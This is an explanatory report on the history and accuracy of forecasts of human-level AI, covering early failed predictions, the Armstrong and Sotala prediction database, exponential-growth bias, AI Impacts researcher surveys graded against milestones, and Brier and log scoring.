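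Governments lost patience with AI research. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text, and the government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the Lighthill report led Britain to end its support for AI research at all but two universities. In the 1980s companies spent billions of dollars on expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task, but that boom ended too.

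Critics openly cited this history as a reason to doubt the forecasts, and it was a fair one. When similar predictions have failed repeatedly, people have grounds to doubt the next one even before they examine the argument for it.

In a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also explained why the early forecasts would fail. He argued that people rely on intuition and a sense of context that programmers could not write down as rules, so success on simple problems did not show that intelligence was near. He compared claims that it did to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. AI researchers hardly responded, and often misrepresented him when they did. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the researchers, but after reading the report he found Dreyfus largely correct about the AI of the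 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of his day. Today's models run on digital computers but learn from examples, so his argument doesn't apply to them directly.

The early optimism was also less widespread than people now say. In 1960 Simon made his best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists,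 only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

Some eminent people were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel discussion, John McCarthy told John Pierce, research director of Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted".

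At the same event Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Anyone who had compared computers with brains, as Moravec later did, would have concluded that this had to wait for faster computers. Muehlhauser found only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. The famous failures are therefore stronger evidence against the hunches of a few enthusiastic founders than against extrapolation, although Moravec's 1978 forecast also failed.

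### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

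If people in 1960, 1985 and 2010 all answer "twenty years", their answers contain no information about when AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because people develop good judgment on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and nobody had received feedback on a date for human-level AI. They also mention a more cynical explanation, which is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too far off for the forecast to be proved wrong during their career. The clustering of forecasts around twenty years fits that explanation, but it doesn't establish anyone's motive.

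The best-known finding, that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The column the authors had used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert opinion. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Sotala agreed with the correction, and in a post of his own, Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, called himself "naturally embarrassed", while pointing out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

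| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI were the most optimistic group. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

The sample is also lopsided, so the joke applies mostly to people who publish predictions. In a later version with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser traced 46 to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. People who expect no such AI for a century seldom write books saying so. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online reading group's discussion of forecasting, roughly compared surveys with public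 statements by similar people and found that the surveys gave dates up to 23 years later.

Poor feedback is a problem for sceptics too. A researcher who says AI is centuries away has had no more practice at getting such forecasts right than one who says it is twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala noted that simple models often do better than experts' unaided judgement. Armstrong's introduction to a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, lists the superiority of models over expert judgement among the paper's lessons. This work gives at least as much reason to doubt the experts who dismissed Kurzweil's and Moravec's curves as to doubt the curves themselves.

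### A curve without a mechanism

Critics of Moravec and Kurzweil had already objected that fast hardware doesn't come with the software to make it intelligent. Armstrong and Sotala extend this objection to all forecasts of the type they call "Moore's law hence AI", Moore's law being the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They distinguish progress that comes from grind, meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. Video game publishers, for example, often announce release dates that are too early, but seldom absurdly so. Insight is much harder to forecast, and many forecasters never showed that AI could be built without it.

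This objection was sound in both 1988 and 1999, because nobody yet knew how to turn cheap computing into general intelligence. That gap was a reason to be uncertain about the forecasts, but some critics went further and claimed that general intelligence was centuries away. This was a forecast too, and they offered no mechanism to support it either.

A trend can also be reliable even when nobody fully understands what drives it. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone a little differently. Moore's law did well on this test because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. That supports the hardware half of the forecast. Scaling laws have since supplied part of the missing mechanism for the software half by relating computation to error.

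Insight may also depend more on sustained effort than the critics thought. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that deep learning has not needed much new theory in the last decade and a half. Patel also reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer, the network design published in 2017 that underlies modern language models, two years earlier. If ideas tend to arrive once enough people have enough computing power, hardware trends are a rough guide to when they will arrive. That is easy to believe in hindsight but hard to test. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and few people expected the proof that came in November.

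Shannon wrote in 1963 that forecasters tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are usually "far too conservative". He also noted that because they work from past trends, they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

### Underestimating exponential growth

Psychologists began testing the first half of Shannon's remark in the 1970s. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. If the true series is

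y = e^(bx)

where x counts the steps and b sets the rate of growth, then a simple formula described the answers well:

estimate = α · e^(βbx)

A person with perfect intuition would have α = 1 and β = 1. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported that α was 1 or slightly more, but β was typically below 0.2. If a quantity doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold in ten years, but a person with a β of 0.2 expects it to grow about fourfold.

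Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, ran a later test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. They asked 227 Swiss students of subjects such as law, medicine and architecture how many people would be infected after 30 days in a country that started with 974 cases. They gave half the students the daily growth rate and the other half the equivalent doubling time.

| Growth the students heard | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
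|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | about 1,000,000 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

The error was far larger for fast growth, and describing growth in doubling times made it much smaller. Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it, since more than 80% of the students in each half expected most of the others to answer too low.

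People make the same mistake with real data. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to recall case numbers for the previous five days, and their answers understated the growth by 45.7%. In another of their experiments, everyone learned that cases were doubling every three days. Those who worked forward in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who jumped straight to day 15. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that their 521 participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth. The error was smaller for people who knew more mathematics or saw a logarithmic scale. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents the original experiment as flawed research that scientists went on citing during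 the pandemic, but the later experiments don't depend on it.

It is a conjecture that this bias led anyone to dismiss an AI forecast. The closest thing to a documented case is Todd, who partly blamed a low FrontierMath forecast on misjudging how big a step the early gains were. The critics were often specialists who used doubling times and logarithmic charts, and the bias is smallest under those conditions. The forecasts from LEAP's panel are also a reason to doubt that the bias is the only explanation. A straight line drawn from the April 2026 record through the median expert's forecast for that December reaches an 80% time horizon of eight hours in September 2028, but the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. That is slower growth than the experts would have predicted by mistaking the exponential for a straight line, so at least some of them must have expected progress to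 slow down.

### Life extension and fundraising

Kurzweil has written at length about living long enough to live forever, and he will be 81 in 2029, his forecast date for human-level AI. Critics have therefore suspected him of wishful thinking. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, generalised this suspicion into the "Maes–Garreau law", under which people predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death, so the law fails as a description of forecasters in general, though statistics cannot settle whether it is true of any one person.

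A forecaster's strange beliefs are a fair reason to discount a prediction that rests only on their judgement, but they matter less when the forecaster shows their working. Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a non-expert's prediction would seem more or less convincing if it came from Warren Buffett, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. Moravec's calculation would be just as convincing from any of them, because anyone can redo it. Schmidt's forecasts relied mostly on what insiders had told him, so accepting them requires trusting his judgement.

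Money is a better-documented influence. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Company leaders today raise far larger sums on the promise of AGI, and this has probably affected some of what they say. But in Todd's scoring, most other groups missed by more than they did, and were too pessimistic. Discounting the leaders' forecasts slightly would have been wise, but anyone who ignored them because of the leaders' financial interests would have been further from the truth.

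### Reputations

Researchers risked their credibility by making forecasts like Kurzweil's. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984, during the expert systems boom, he opened a panel discussion by describing "deep unease" among experienced colleagues, who feared that high expectations would end in disaster. The panel introduced the term "AI winter" for that disaster, and McDermott urged researchers to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". Muehlhauser's impression is that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures.

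This is first-hand evidence that researchers worried about their field's reputation, but not that they privately expected AGI soon and kept quiet. The evidence for the 2000s is even weaker, because Aaronson recalls what computer scientists believed, not what they were afraid to say. If many researchers had been afraid to say they expected AGI soon, we would expect surveys to give earlier dates than signed statements, because surveys usually publish answers only in aggregate. The comparison from the reading group found the opposite, though enthusiasts' eagerness to publish could be hiding the effect of fear.

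According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a 2023 forum post, Hofstadter had been expressing alarm about AI in private since at least 2014, while people widely cited his public criticism of language models. He may have seen no conflict, because a person can think little of GPT-3 and still fear its successors.

Fear for one's reputation is no argument against a forecast. Where it exists, it is a reason to give less weight to experts' silence.

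### Dates and definitions

Minsky told the 1961 panel that he would bet on a properly programmed IBM 704 learning to read print faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait ..." In 1977, McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years, a range too wide for anyone to hold against him.

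Forecasters who name a single year face the opposite complaint, that they claim to know something nobody can know. The complaint is fair if they give no range, and readers who took *AI 2027* for a firm prediction of 2027 had some excuse. But critics can also check a date. Armstrong and Sotala list willingness to make clear, verifiable predictions as one of the few outward signs that an expert is worth listening to. By that standard, Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 deserves more respect than McCarthy's prediction of five to 500 years, whichever turns out to be closer.

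Vague definitions are harder to defend, because they let a forecaster decide afterwards what counts as success. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, which readers can't understand without going back to his paper. Terms are still ambiguous today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may mean by AI "timelines", ranging from the first system with some particular ability, through the point at which people can no longer change the outcome, to the death of everyone. A critic can reasonably ask which of these a forecast is about before taking it seriously.

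### What changed people's minds

Hofstadter explained his change of mind on a podcast in June 2023. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter* he recalls thinking that it would be "hundreds of years" before machines came near the human mind. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He called it traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and said this "just shows that I'm naive". Asked how soon machines would overtake people, he wavered between five and twenty years and also said he had no idea. He remained critical of the new systems, and The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat them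 as reliable authorities about the world.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made these systems possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about their dangers. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he said of AI smarter than people, as quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. "Obviously, I no longer think that." AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* also quotes his reasoning, which was to compare AI with how it had been five years earlier and then "take the difference and propagate forwards". This is a crude trend-based forecast, with two data points and no measured quantity. Critics had attacked Kurzweil for forecasts less crude than this, but Hinton's carried more weight because he knew the technology better than almost anyone and had long expected slower progress.

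Patel changed position later and argued for the change more fully. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and in early 2026 still thought superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, calling this a wild claim, "one that I myself didn't believe even a couple of months ago".

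Some of the evidence was about AI companies. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks there was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel was most impressed by mathematics, where AI had gone from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which machines excel, because researchers can measure whether a change improves a model without needing to understand why.

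Patel has not withdrawn the old objection that models lack people's basic ability to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, Patel still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But Patel now thinks this matters less, because an AI that is good only at AI research could help build one that is good at the rest. The critic Cindy Wu replied that most of the difficulty is in choosing a measure that AI can't game. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as a model's error on text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

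Mowshowitz thought that many of the people who changed their minds that month were "fixing their failure to update previously", since METR had mostly confirmed what the companies were already saying. Others have changed their views much less. Erdil told Patel on 27 November that he expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but his median date for the full automation of work is still 2040.

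## What have surveys of AI researchers predicted, and how accurate were they?

The best evidence of what AI researchers in general expected comes from four large surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's data, has led all four. The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from one of these surveys.

### How the surveys work

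In 2016 and 2022, Grace's team invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its surveys. For 2023, the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 of them responded, or 15% of those with a working address. Each respondent could claim $50 for the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes.

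| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing all tasks (HLMI) | Even chance of machines doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

A fourth survey followed in December 2024, with over 1,000 respondents. AI Impacts published it in September 2026.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. They had to ignore work in which being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Half of them gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

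The researchers then fitted a smooth curve, from a family called the gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast of n people is the average of their curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. People usually call this the median forecast, but it isn't the median of the respondents' own dates.

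The distinction matters most when opinion is split. Suppose half the respondents are certain that machines will do every job by 2050, and the other half are certain that this won't happen before 2250. The average curve rises to 50% in 2050 and stays there until 2250, so a handful of answers could move the published date by 200 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found a milder version of this split in the 2023 answers about occupations. Many respondents put the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100%.

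Adamczewski also objected to the gamma curves, which have only two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But using curves that pass through every point barely changed the combined result.

### All tasks or all occupations

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks and 774 answered the one about all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 77 years later in 2016.

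Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all of them. (In 2023 the most popular category for this last job was "computer and mathematical".)

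Smaller changes in wording also affected the forecasts. The combined forecast for HLMI was 17 years away among people who named years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

The researchers had a third way to get a date, which amounts to a simple trend-based forecast. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extended each answer in a straight line. An area that had covered half the distance in ten years would have ten years to go. The median result was 19 years, or 2042. This date is for a typical research area rather than for everything people do, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others, but it is close to the forecast for all tasks and 74 years earlier than the one for all occupations. If anything it should be too late, because 60% of respondents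 said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

The same survey can therefore support a date of 2042, 2047 or 2116. Adamczewski got 2073 by merging the answers about tasks and occupations and taking medians instead of averages, but had very low confidence that medians were better. Most coverage of the survey used the date for tasks, which made the researchers look more confident of early success than they were in their other answers.

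Individual researchers also disagreed so widely that it is hard to call their forecasts a consensus. Among those who named a year by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving, the middle 70% gave dates from 7 to 50 years away. Yet only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date. Most respondents probably had no settled view and came up with an answer when asked, which is how the blogger Scott Alexander explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations.

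### Grading the 2016 forecasts

Nobody can grade the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) yet. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. The researchers also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to winning at poker, and many of those dates have now passed.

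In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, graded the 2016 forecasts and found them about right overall. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. He judged two dates exactly right, 2019 for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker and 2023 for AI writing good high-school history essays. Only one milestone, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

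But his count is more favorable to the researchers than the dates in his own table, which show eight milestones late or overdue. He also credits AI with turning a video into a 3D scene in 2021 and transcribing accented speech in 2022, but lists both as unmet when he grades the next survey. Without those two, four milestones were early and eight were late. The 2016 researchers would then have been slightly too optimistic, though no forecast had yet missed by more than five years.

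Grading in 2023 also hid the worst forecasts, because they still counted as undecided. The researchers had expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066. An AI that can settle problems that professionals couldn't solve for decades should find a student competition easy, so the Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. The theorem forecast was roughly 40 years too late, although the AI was also supposed to think of the theorems itself, and people still choose most of the problems.

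### Grading the later surveys

The 2022 survey used the same questions, and its forecasts were much less accurate. By the time of Alexander's review, nine milestones had been reached earlier than the median forecast, and none on time or later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range.

Some milestones had been reached before the survey began. The researchers expected AI to write simple Python code, such as a program that sorts a list, in 2025, but Alexander dates this to 2021. They expected the poker milestone in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. They may have assumed that the survey asked only about milestones not yet reached.

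ChatGPT is a fairer test, because OpenAI released it less than four months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges decided that it met five milestones, which the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away. The error looks even larger given that the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, everything ChatGPT could do in November 2022 was already feasible when the researchers answered the survey.

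| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
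| Prove theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | Mostly, by 2026 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players, seeing only the screen | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet |

The biggest miss was about research mathematics. According to Todd, the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey, about 28 years before that date. The 2023 wording requires the AI to solve a problem from a list without further human input. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not meet that condition, because Alpöge guided Claude, but most of OpenAI's October results would.

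Researchers also mispredicted the order in which AI would reach milestones. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a famous mathematical problem. According to AI Impacts, they expected the novel in about 2030, but AI solved such a problem four years before that date. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order researchers expected and the actual order.

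Another group of experts was less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the LEAP panel, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Part of the difference is that this forecast also covered cases where AI only helped.

The forecasts that proved too optimistic were mostly about games and robots. When Alexander wrote, AI could not yet beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, which researchers had expected in 2021, or handle telephone banking as well as people do, which they had expected in 2022. AI may since have managed some of the tasks he listed as unmet, but not laundry, at least at human speed, which Erdil was still predicting for 2027 last month. On the whole, researchers overestimated AI's physical skill and its ability to learn a game quickly,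 and greatly underestimated its ability in language and mathematics.

### Were researchers learning, or following events?

The predicted date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The date for all occupations moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023. The larger pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't explain these shifts, because respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

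That change could reflect learning, since a sensible forecaster should revise a date when surprising evidence arrives. But someone who had learned that AI was progressing faster should also have known what it could already do, and should have moved related forecasts in the same direction. The 2022 respondents put existing abilities years into the future. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents' dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later, even though the date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. This makes little sense, because HLMI requires the ability to do every task.

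Alexander suggests that researchers choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable for the difficulty of the task, whatever the year. Such a forecast is accurate only if the researchers happen to be asked that long before the task is achieved. On this account, the 2016 researchers were lucky in their timing, and those who gave similar answers in 2022 were not.

The dates in Alexander's tables fit this fairly well. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years ahead. In 2022, 22 of the 32 were exactly five or ten years ahead. Every date would have moved six years later if researchers had kept the same waiting times, and none would have moved if they had kept their original dates. The median date moved three years later.

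The forecasts for mathematics are the best evidence that researchers were learning. Between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, they moved their forecast for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027 and their forecast for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Both changes were in the right direction, and the new Putnam date was nearly right. But two years after ChatGPT's release, researchers still expected AI to take another 30 years to solve a famous open problem.

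The panel's 2026 forecast for AGI doesn't suggest that experts have begun to anticipate events either. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about a commercially available AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

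The condition makes 2050 sound earlier than it is. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only a 40% chance by 2050. An even chance overall corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional scale, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.)

LEAP's definition is strict about quality, but it is easier to meet than HLMI in two respects, because it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. Even so, LEAP's date was no earlier than the one AI researchers gave in 2023. LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress. Members who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 changed their views little. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

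Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, who gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. In more than a decade of surveys since then, with different people and definitions, the most widely reported dates have stayed between 2040 and 2061. These dates may still prove right, but on the milestones that can be checked, researchers' forecasts have mostly lagged behind actual progress, often considerably.

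### Who answered, and who didn't

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, so the people who ignored the invitation could in principle have held very different views. As a precaution, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people little reason to accept or refuse because of their opinions. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it. Another survey of AI researchers with a similar number of respondents had a response rate of 4%.

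Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. Citation counts made no significant difference to the date people gave for HLMI, but people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest. This group was 84% as likely as average to answer but still made up about 39% of respondents. Roughly correcting for its lower response rate therefore brings the combined date forward by less than a year. By comparison, the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations differed by 69 years.

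Sarma and colleagues list a different concern, that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, those researchers were still not optimistic about AI progress in mathematics.

The choice of whom to invite probably matters more than who replied. Publishing at NeurIPS shows expertise in machine learning, which is different from expertise in predicting when machines will be able to do all human work. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Grace herself writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

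## How can a good forecaster be told from a lucky one?

Alexander could grade the AI Impacts surveys because Grace's team had published dated answers to specific questions. Most forecasters provide much less to grade. A forecaster has to name an event and a deadline, and also settle in advance how to decide whether the event has happened.

Whether a forecast came true can depend on the exact conditions it set. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked under the students' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. But an earlier version of the challenge for AI to win IMO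 gold required the AI to be open source before the contest began. OpenAI's model was an unreleased experiment, so under that condition a forecast of success would have been judged wrong.

On the page for the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one bettor posted terms that dealt with several such problems. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025. It could write formal or ordinary proofs and try many candidates, but it had to submit a single proof for each problem, and a partly correct proof earned no credit.

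### Scoring a probability

Once people know the outcome, a scoring rule turns a stated probability into a number. The Brier score is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is

L = −ln(probability given to what happened)

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold by the time it did, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

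| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if AI had failed | Log score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Someone who always answers 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The Brier score squares the error because otherwise forecasters would do better by exaggerating. Suppose a woman believes that rain is 70% likely. If her score were the plain difference between her forecast and the outcome, she could expect 0.42 by honestly answering 70% and only 0.30 by answering 100%. With squared errors, if her true belief is q, her expected score is

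q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on her answer, and the first is smallest when p = q, so she does best by giving her real opinion. The log score has the same property.

The Brier score and the log score treat confident mistakes very differently. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so the two groups in the table look almost equally bad. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98 and one who gave it 0.01% gets 1.00, while their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The log score is therefore more informative for rare events, but it lets a single rash answer ruin a long record, and anyone who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

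### What one question can prove

Dividing 8.6 by 2.3 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 to 1 in favour of the domain experts. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now think it about 79% likely that the experts understood this question better. But a reader who began with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters, because of their record on other questions, should still favour them by 2.7 to 1.

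The test was also lopsided. If AI had missed gold, the superforecasters would have gained an advantage of only 1.07 to 1, because both groups had expected a miss. Also, anyone who gives many events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 to happen.

How many questions would settle the matter? Suppose that the experts' 8.6% is exactly right for a long series of separate events, and that the superforecasters give each of them 2.3%. Each question then adds, on average,

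0.086 × ln(0.086/0.023) + 0.914 × ln(0.914/0.977) ≈ 0.052

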